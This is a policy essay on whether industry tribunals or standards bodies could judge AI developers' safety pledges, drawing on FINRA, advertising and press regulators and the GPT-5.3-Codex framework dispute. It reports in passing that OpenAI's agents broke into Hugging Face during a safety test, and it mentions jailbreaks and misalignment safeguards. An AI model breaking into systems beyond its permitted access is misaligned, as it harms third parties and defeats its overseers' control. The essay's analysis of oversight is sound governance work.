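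The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists financed. The Fund awarded $4 million in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million in its second, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One grant produced 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments on viruses. A tribunal could use such a test to check a developer's claim that its model lacks dangerous biological skills.

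In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, such as improving safeguards and designing tests, but bringing a complaint against another member is not among them. If a member learned this way that a competitor had ignored a weakness the competitor had promised to fix, the member could protect its own models but apparently could not use the information as evidence.

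The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. That is a good reason to keep the shared files from a tribunal, but it doesn't justify having no tribunal. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforces the rules.

### Could the Forum expel a member?

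A company that wants to join must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for managing them. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and it must contribute money for at least three years. These conditions could be the beginning of a code. If a member's safety reviews became a formality, a critic could fairly argue that the company no longer qualified.

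But critics cannot make that argument from the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, which does not mention later checks, complaints or expulsion. The Forum's bylaws may let it remove a member, as many associations' bylaws do.

The board would probably make that decision, and each member appoints one director. All six directors named in the 2025 annual report work for member companies, most of them in policy jobs. At its launch, the Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. Its current governance summary mentions only the executive director and the members' representatives.

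Members also pay the Forum's running costs. They contributed $2 million in the year to June 2024, according to a tax return republished by the website Siviq, and the annual report gives revenue of $3 million for 2025. These totals would fit a fee of $500,000 each from the four founders and later from the six members, but this is a guess. Cost is probably not why the Forum has no tribunal, since the PMCPA runs one on a similar income.

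The Frontier Model Forum seems to have stayed out of public disputes about its members' pledges. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. No title in the Forum's *Publications*, which also lists its news announcements, mentions that dispute or any other alleged breach by a member.

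### Does any other body come closer?

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It has since admitted many universities, charities and news organisations, so its membership is much broader than the Forum's. The Partnership publishes guidance on releasing AI models safely but does not rule on complaints. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

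Some outsiders judge developers without their agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety work and concludes that their frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Poor grades may embarrass a company, but the company has not promised to accept them or to hand over the records behind a disputed test.

Meta's Oversight Board is the technology industry's nearest equivalent to a tribunal. Since October 2020 it has reviewed Meta's decisions about posts on the company's social networks. Users can appeal to the Board and Meta can refer cases, but the Board chooses which to hear. Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta has to respond to these but doesn't have to adopt them. Meta funds the Board through a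 trust, to which it committed $130 million initially and another $150 million in 2022. Because of the trust, Meta cannot simply cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes, though it can decline to add more.

The Board has sometimes struggled to obtain evidence. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The Board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be indefinite, and Facebook then limited it to two years. Later that year, documents leaked by a former employee revealed how extensively Facebook gave prominent users special treatment. The Board concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about this practice.

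Meta also writes the rules that the Board applies. When Meta relaxed its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025, the Board could criticise the haste but not stop the change. The Board was still taking cases in 2026, including its first about a permanent account ban. It can make binding rulings on content and accounts on Meta's platforms, but not on whether Meta tested an AI model as promised.

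Still, the Oversight Board shows that a single technology company can accept an outside judge. A frontier developer could do the same for its safety pledges without first agreeing on a code or procedure with its competitors.

### Testing the explanations

The Forum does not appear to have explained why it does not judge its members. Several facts in its documents might explain this, but any conclusion about the companies' motives is an inference.

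The Frontier Model Forum's members have no shared code. Each has published its own safety framework, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), and METR lists 12 such policies across the industry. The lack of a shared code would make a tribunal's work harder but not impossible. NAD judges advertisers on claims they wrote themselves, and the Oversight Board applies Meta's own rules.

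Some common rules are also emerging. Meserole's testimony cites a draft American standard for safety frameworks. In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the rating combines the size and range of the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks with how easily attackers could find and use it. The scale does not rate companies, but if developers promised to fix every jailbreak above a certain rating within a week, a panel could use it to decide whether a developer had broken that promise.

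The Forum's mandate covers research, good practice and sharing information, and does not mention judging anyone. This reason is also documented, but it explains little because the founding companies chose the mandate.

The members' control over the Forum is a more plausible explanation. Every director ruling on a complaint would work for either the accused company or one of its competitors. An offended member could also leave, which would cut the Forum's income by a sixth if the fees are equal. But the PMCPA, which also belongs to a trade association, is independent enough to rule regularly against the association's members. The AI companies could have set up a similar body, so their control explains why the present board would be a poor judge, but not why they haven't done so.

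The Forum also has no backstop, which would weaken any rulings it made. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the Press Complaints Commission judged British newspapers for more than two decades without a backstop.

The documented caution about antitrust law concerns only information sharing. The members' lawyers helped define the scope of the 2025 agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and Meserole called for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Neither source shows that the members considered a tribunal and rejected it on legal advice.

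### What made other industries accept judgment?

The remaining explanation is that nobody has threatened AI developers with anything worse than a tribunal. Several older industries set up their tribunals under such a threat:

| Tribunal | What happened first | What the industry faced otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| NASD (FINRA's predecessor), 1939 | The 1929 crash led Congress to create the SEC and then to authorise self-regulation of brokers outside the exchanges | Direct regulation by the SEC |
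| NAD, 1971 | Consumer campaigners attacked misleading advertising, and the FTC began ordering whole industries to produce evidence for their claims | Stricter federal regulation |
| PCC, 1991 | Public anger at intrusive reporting led to a government inquiry under the lawyer David Calcutt | A tribunal created by law |

The threat to the British press was the most explicit. Calcutt's 1990 report recommended giving newspapers 18 months to show that a new complaints commission could work, with a statutory tribunal to follow if it failed. The PCC opened within months. In 1993 Calcutt judged it ineffective and recommended the statutory tribunal, but the government did not create one. Under the threat, newspapers had set up the PCC but had not given it the powers it later needed to investigate phone hacking.

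Outside pressure does not always lead an industry to create a tribunal. After a 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the chemical industry responded with the Responsible Care program, which began without one. A company can also create a tribunal without being given an ultimatum. Meta faced heavy public criticism when it created the Oversight Board, but no government had threatened to impose a tribunal if Meta did not set one up.

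What the government asks for may matter as much as how hard it pushes. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including the Forum's four founders. One commitment was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards and good practice. The founders announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. The commitments did not include a body to hear complaints, and the companies did not create one. It is an inference that they would have done so if the White House had asked.

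Developers also have less to gain from a tribunal that would not spare them regulation. California now enforces some of their safety commitments directly through SB 53, and an industry panel would not exempt them from that law.

Pressure on the companies has grown since 2023. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight in September 2026, the same month that plans emerged for a new standards body run by the three companies. But no government appears to have given AI developers a deadline like Calcutt's to set up a body to hear complaints against them.

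## What would the AI standards bodies proposed in 2026 be able to decide?

Several people proposed an AI body on FINRA's model in 2026, but only Mark Thomas explained in any detail how it would decide that a developer had broken its rules. His design depends on a law that Congress has not passed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body that could open sooner, but its enforcement powers have not been made public. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by December 31, though nobody appears to be responsible for ruling on a breach.

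### From an article to a draft executive order

On April 29, Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a supervising agency and require every large AI developer to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO, and the Forum would then write binding rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI regulation in June. Google proposed a body called "FARO" that copied FINRA's structure. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body with industry funding and federal supervision to be working before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modeled on FINRA and report to the SEC.

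Thomas recounts these events in a second article, published on July 30, and gives one reason for the sudden interest. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and the White House had then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Thomas writes that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

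The White House drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, says the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Stan attributes the delay to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with that account. It is unclear whether the order would have carried out Bessent's plan.

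Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by early 2027. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and does not appear to have opened by early December.

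| Proposal | Who writes the rules? | Who decides that a company broke them? | Sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's July design | The SRO, with its supervisor's approval | SRO staff, then a formal adjudication if the company contests the finding | Extra tests or monitoring from the SRO; suspension or large fines from the supervisor | The SRO's board, the supervisor, then a federal court |
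| Google's FARO and Hassabis's body | An industry body under federal supervision | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| The plan Bessent helped develop | A regulator reporting to the SEC | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance | None known | None known |

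### How Thomas's body would enforce its rules

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals. He writes that they broadly agree that models should meet certain standards before release, but do not specify who would check or what would happen if a developer disputed the result.

In his own design, enforcement staff would work separately from the test designers and would examine a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including models that only the developer's employees would use. This would avoid a gap like the one that let FINRA miss Bernard Madoff's fraud.

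Suppose examiners find that a developer's engineers used a new model for two months before anyone ran the required biological-risk test. If the developer accepts the finding, the SRO might order extra testing. If the developer contests it, the two sides try to settle the dispute and repair the problem, and only the rare conflicts they can't settle go to formal adjudication. A developer that loses could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

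Thomas doesn't say who would conduct that first adjudication. On a panel like FINRA's, the industry members might work for the accused company's closest rivals. Because he prefers settlement, the public would learn little about breaches unless the SRO published its settlements, as FINRA does. Since examiners would start cases, outsiders would have no evident right to a ruling, although his April article calls for strong protection for whistleblowers.

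The two articles differ on who should impose the heaviest penalties. Thomas's April article gives the example of a model that scores above a danger threshold on the Forum's biological-risk test. If its developer released it without completing further tests, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. Under the July design, the SRO would mostly handle examinations and lighter sanctions, such as stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would focus on serious violations that called for suspending a released model or imposing a large fine.

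The later version is better because a government agency, rather than a board that includes the product's competitors, would decide whether to take a product off the market. But it also exposes the most important decisions to politics, since the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. An administration on good terms with one developer could let its models stay on the market, and the SRO could impose only its lighter sanctions.

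### Would it punish its own members?

Thomas gives several reasons to expect enforcement. A rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually want the SRO to enforce it against rivals. The law would also require the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for failing or bring cases itself. The threat from the supervisor seems more reliable than rivalry, because if every developer found the same biological-risk test slow and expensive, none would gain much from strict enforcement.

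The board would have to hear appeals and approve rules, so its membership matters. The industry would elect its own governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove a governor. These rules would make it hard for a president or a single company to control the board, but the industry governors could still block any independent candidate they expected to be strict.

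Thomas would also let the SRO license the safety officers who sign off on a developer's tests. The licence would make an officer personally accountable and would still be useful in their next job. An officer who risked losing it might refuse to certify a test that never took place, even under pressure from a manager.

A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to customers. Thomas argues that this would dilute any one developer's financial influence over the SRO. It would do so only partly, because some of the companies also develop AI models.

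Even with these powers, the SRO would judge developers by its own rules, which might not include their safety pledges. If Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every six months and the SRO required one every year, a report published after nine months would break the pledge but not the rule. The SRO could solve this by requiring members to keep their published pledges. But developers might then promise less, as they can under any system that enforces voluntary pledges.

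### What the Standards Authority might do with old pledges

If the reports are right, the Standards Authority would deal more directly with pledges. According to 李, its four main tasks would be to support outside tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. These details come from The Information's anonymous sources, and the plans may have changed since September.

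By spelling out commitments, the authority could remove one of the main obstacles to judging AI companies. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is too vague for a panel to apply as written. The authority might decide that, for biological risk, the phrase means giving an outside evaluator at least two weeks with the finished model and fixing every serious weakness before release. A panel could then check when the evaluator got access and what the developer fixed. The authority could also clarify the Seoul commitments, under which each company chose its own danger thresholds.

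But the companies that made the vague promises would help define them, so the definitions could be lenient. The authority might decide that giving evaluators two days with an unfinished model was enough. A developer that had previously given them two weeks could then cut the time and claim to be following the industry standard. Publishing each original pledge beside the standard that replaced it would let outsiders see whether the developer's obligations had weakened.

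Writing a clear standard is also a different job from ruling on breaches of it. Stan reports that the companies based the plan on FINRA but that the authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out". The authority might be able to demand records and fine or expel members, or it might have no real powers at all. The plan to accredit auditors is the clearest hint that it could judge anyone, since it could presumably refuse or withdraw accreditation. It might therefore be able to punish an auditor for a careless report before it could punish a developer for skipping a test.

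Its members could change this by agreeing in a contract to hand over test records, accept an independent panel's findings and let the panel publish them. They could also copy the authority's standards into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to follow. The state might then be able to act against a company that ignored a standard, even though the authority had no legal power.

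The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. 李 reports that some members of the group doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to add further tests. But OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, one of the June plans, points out that the government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence. That is a good argument against leaving tests for weapons-related dangers to a private body, and OpenAI made it about three months before the plan for such a body became public.

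The people under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet contacted some of them. Christiano could still advise on tests while holding his board seat, but he could not credibly help judge a complaint against OpenAI.

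### The White House accord

Five days after the report on the Standards Authority, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though the White House's December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI. Neither list includes Microsoft or Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

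Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the one-page accord: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A court cannot enforce a moral obligation, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. It mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

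The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table below covers how anyone would know whether a company had kept its word.

| Deadline | Commitment | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Staff and the auditor |
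| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Anyone, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Anyone |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Staff and the auditor |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The directors, though a company that tried and failed would still have kept its word |

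The auditor has to be in place by December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet its commitment in full by signing a contract on December 30, even if the first report were still a year away.

Each company mostly decides what its controls contain. The White House says the controls should monitor models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such monitoring is a reasonable response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test. If one of the six companies has a similar incident in March 2027, a critic might call it a breach of the accord. The company might reply that it had the controls it promised and never guaranteed they would work.

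The auditor could report on the controls, and the committee of the company's own directors could decide whether the company had complied, but neither would have to hear the critic. There is no public sign that the White House's AI task force can rule on a breach or penalise a company, although its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, once ran the SEC. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

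In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai asks who checks the auditors (Desai, 2026). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The Standards Authority could eventually accredit auditors, but it may not open until 2027, and the six companies have to choose theirs by the end of December. A company could therefore pick an undemanding auditor before anyone had set a standard for auditors.

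### Could a private body lawfully hold these powers?

The constitutional objections apply mainly to a body that gets its power from Congress. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation has cited the Appointments Clause in arguing against proposals for a FINRA for AI. The Cato Institute's complaint that FINRA is private only when convenient would also apply to such a body.

Thomas tries to satisfy the related doctrine on private use of government power by giving the supervisor final authority over the SRO. The supervisor would approve every new rule, could write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately to a request, and could bring its own cases. In his April article, he also suggests giving people under investigation protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which includes the right to silence, and these protections would answer part of Cato's complaint.

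Thomas's answer to Morgan is weaker. Thomas values the SRO's board because the president could not remove its members, which he expects would protect AI policy from sudden political changes. Morgan considers such a body unlawful precisely because it is free from presidential control. The argument that FINRA began as an association of brokers has protected it so far, but would be less help to a new body that Congress had designed from the start.

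The Standards Authority would mostly avoid the issue by having no government power. The White House accord avoids it for the same reason.

### Would the companies be judging themselves?

The most obvious objection to all these designs is that the companies would have too much influence over rules meant to restrain them. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI in the same week that the authority's plans became public. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, more cynically, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

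Thomas replies that companies already greatly influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would replace some of this with a public process. He also doubts that a government agency could do the work, because he estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Both points support choosing a supervised SRO over an ordinary agency. They give little support to the Standards Authority, which would have the industry's expertise and money but no supervisor, and no duty yet to consult the public.

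### Smaller and open-weight developers

Smaller companies worry that the largest will write rules that keep them out. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reported. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a related complaint that small AI companies made in August about the secrecy of a separate federal rulebook.

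Thomas thinks the danger is modest because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following the rules would not decide who could compete. That argument is persuasive about the cost of paperwork but less so about delay, because a rule that held up every release by three months would hurt a company with one product much more than Google.

He proposes that membership start with companies whose models took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and that the supervisor control changes to this threshold so that established members could not set it to suit themselves. He admits that the threshold measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. A company that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation could fall outside the rules until the supervisor noticed.

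Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download and run them. A panel could order a developer to withdraw one, but it could not retrieve the copies already downloaded. Under Thomas's design, companies deploying open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules and have no part in running the SRO. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. Anyone offering one commercially would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards. This would spare small companies the cost of testing, but it would confirm Gomez's complaint that they would have no say in the rules.

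### Meta and Nvidia

李 reports that the organisers don't expect the Standards Authority's first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, though their models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough. Membership is still undecided. If Meta stayed out, people with complaints about its models couldn't take them to the Authority, just as readers of the *Daily Express* couldn't take complaints about it to the Press Complaints Commission after the paper's publisher left.

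Huang objects to more than the proposed membership. In mid-September he called predictions of disaster from AI "irresponsible" and unscientific. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it could lose sales if a regulator slowed those developers down. Yet Nvidia and Meta both signed the White House accord two weeks later. They may have signed because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and review its own compliance, while the stalled executive order would have given those decisions to someone else.

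Thomas proposes compulsory membership, which would stop a company from staying out but requires an act of Congress. Meta and Nvidia reportedly helped stop an executive order, which needed only the president's signature.

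## Would a tribunal work with a few AI companies and rare technical disputes?

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread it. No industry body existed to decide who was right. The dispute is a good test case for an AI tribunal because both sides argued in public and the disputed text is short.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

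OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on February 5. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several duties, including one concerning misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The version of the framework then in force, dated April 2025, required OpenAI to have strong safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by its own staff. So this duty depended on how OpenAI used the model internally, although the public release drew attention to it.

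The watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also alleged a breach of SB 53, which had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

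OpenAI had already raised the issue in a note in the system card, which said it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High capability alone was enough. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

The framework lists risks in one column of a table and safeguards in the next. The risk column describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. A complainant could therefore argue that the safeguards are required even without long-range autonomy. OpenAI could argue that the condition applies to both columns, because the safeguards exist to address the risk beside them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability but added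 the word "probably".

The Midas Project's reading is still the better one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists arguments it could use to show that it has guarded against a misaligned model, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If OpenAI believed this about its model, it could therefore argue it in a Safeguards Report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group would review. That process would make little sense if a lack of autonomy removed the need for the safeguards altogether. OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

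OpenAI's evidence about long-range autonomy was also limited, because it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. The system card reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside test, but that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

No authority appears to have ruled on the allegation. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan's July 2026 article.

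California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it may never settle what the framework required in February.

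### How four tribunals would have handled it

| Tribunal | What it would have to settle first | Who would have to prove the case | Internal records it could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Whether the framework is advertising | OpenAI | Those OpenAI chose to provide |
| PMCPA | Whether the complaint showed a possible breach | The Midas Project | Those OpenAI chose to provide |
| FINRA | Whether its staff should bring a case | FINRA's enforcement staff | Any that OpenAI held, plus testimony from its employees |
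| CAS | Whether OpenAI had agreed to arbitration | The body bringing the case | Mostly those that body had already collected |

If NAD accepted the case, it would find the wording easy to judge, because it holds advertisers to every reasonable interpretation of a claim and OpenAI had admitted that readers could interpret the framework as the Midas Project did. But NAD would probably recommend clearer wording, which OpenAI had already promised.

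To rule on what OpenAI did, the PMCPA would need to know how widely staff used the model, what safeguards covered that use, and what the Safety Advisory Group decided. The Midas Project could prove only part of this, mostly from the system card. But if the PMCPA found a breach, OpenAI would have to sign an undertaking to avoid similar breaches, including with later models.

FINRA could question the people who wrote the framework. If drafts from 2025 showed that they had always meant to include the autonomy condition, OpenAI would have an honest explanation for the framework's poor wording. If nobody had mentioned the condition until the model was nearly ready, OpenAI's account of the "intended meaning" would be much less believable.

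CAS would be well suited to a disagreement about interpretation because three arbitrators would hear full arguments from both sides. But under the anti-doping model, the Midas Project could not bring the case itself. It would have to persuade an equivalent of WADA to investigate and prosecute.

A retired judge could decide most of this dispute, because it is about what a document means. The panel would need technical experts mainly if it accepted OpenAI's reading and then had to decide whether the model was autonomous.

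### Six members instead of three thousand

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually find panellists from firms with no interest in a case. The White House accord has six signatories. If OpenAI were the subject of a case, any industry panellists drawn from the other signatories would come from four competitors or from Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

The tribunal could avoid this problem by having no industry panellists. Independent members could decide the cases and hire experts to explain the technology. Thomas takes a similar view of the appeals board in his proposed SRO. He thinks its members need judgment and skill at adversarial oversight more than scientific eminence, because staff would do the technical work.

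But good experts are expensive. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for an AI engineer, three full-time engineers would cost as much as the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. A small tribunal would do better to hire experts by the day. It would also have to ask about their shareholdings and job prospects, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

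A member could still leave a tribunal that had independent panellists. The Press Complaints Commission lost one large publisher and still covered most of the British press, but a six-member AI tribunal that lost OpenAI would no longer cover one of the most important developers. The tribunal could require members to pay several years' funding in advance and keep jurisdiction over anything a company did before it resigned. These terms would make leaving during a case less attractive, though a developer could still refuse to renew its membership.

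A small membership also gives each company more influence over the rules. Thomas would have members elect the industry's governors so that no company had a guaranteed seat. He accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat until membership passed a set number. With only six members, that arrangement could last for years.

### Perhaps ten cases a year

Nobody knows how many complaints an AI tribunal would receive, but a rough estimate is ten a year. If six companies each released four major models a year, and one release in four led to a complaint specific enough to judge, there would be six cases. Late reports and missed deadlines might add another four. NAD closed 119 cases in 2025, not counting compliance checks, which is about 12 times as many.

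Ten cases a year would not keep a full-time panel busy, so an AI tribunal could keep a list of part-time arbitrators and appoint three when a case arrived. NARB, the American advertising appeal board, decided eight appeals in 2025 using members who had other jobs. The tribunal should choose the arbitrators itself. The same few companies would appear repeatedly, while a campaign group might bring one case in five years, so an arbitrator who depended on the parties for appointments would have a reason to please the developers.

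Precedent would develop slowly, especially because each developer has its own framework. A ruling on OpenAI's phrase "large-scale internal deployment" would be little help in interpreting Anthropic's promise to make a "strong attempt" to control risk.

Advisory opinions, in which a tribunal answers a question about the rules before anyone has brought a complaint, could help. Once OpenAI noticed the ambiguity in its framework, it could have asked whether High cyber capability alone triggered the duty, and a panel could have published an answer before the release. But the boiler-code case against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers began with a misleading reply to just such a question, so the panel would need independent members and should let outsiders comment on how to interpret the pledge. Its opinion should protect the developer only if the developer supplied true facts.

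The tribunal could also open cases on its own initiative. OpenAI promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for three releases between June and September contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged further breaches of SB 53, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but a tribunal employee could have noticed in an afternoon that they were missing from the system cards and asked to see them.

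### Secret evidence about short-lived models

Some disputes would be much more technical than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. After the Hugging Face incident, several critics argued that OpenAI's models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which the company had promised to halt development. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. Even Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough. A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. A panel would have to decide how severe the flaws were, how well Hugging Face had protected itself, and whether the strategy was new.

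The panel would need logs and details of the attack, which OpenAI could reasonably refuse to publish. OpenAI's public summaries already omit information that might help attackers. Under NAD's procedure for trade secrets, the Midas Project would receive only a summary, so it could not check whether OpenAI had handed over all the logs.

An accredited auditor could check the logs for the panel. The auditor should work for the tribunal, because a developer that hired its own auditor could limit what the auditor examined. California's SB 53 does not provide this kind of check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues support the law but also conclude that California needs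 a stronger system for evaluating AI.

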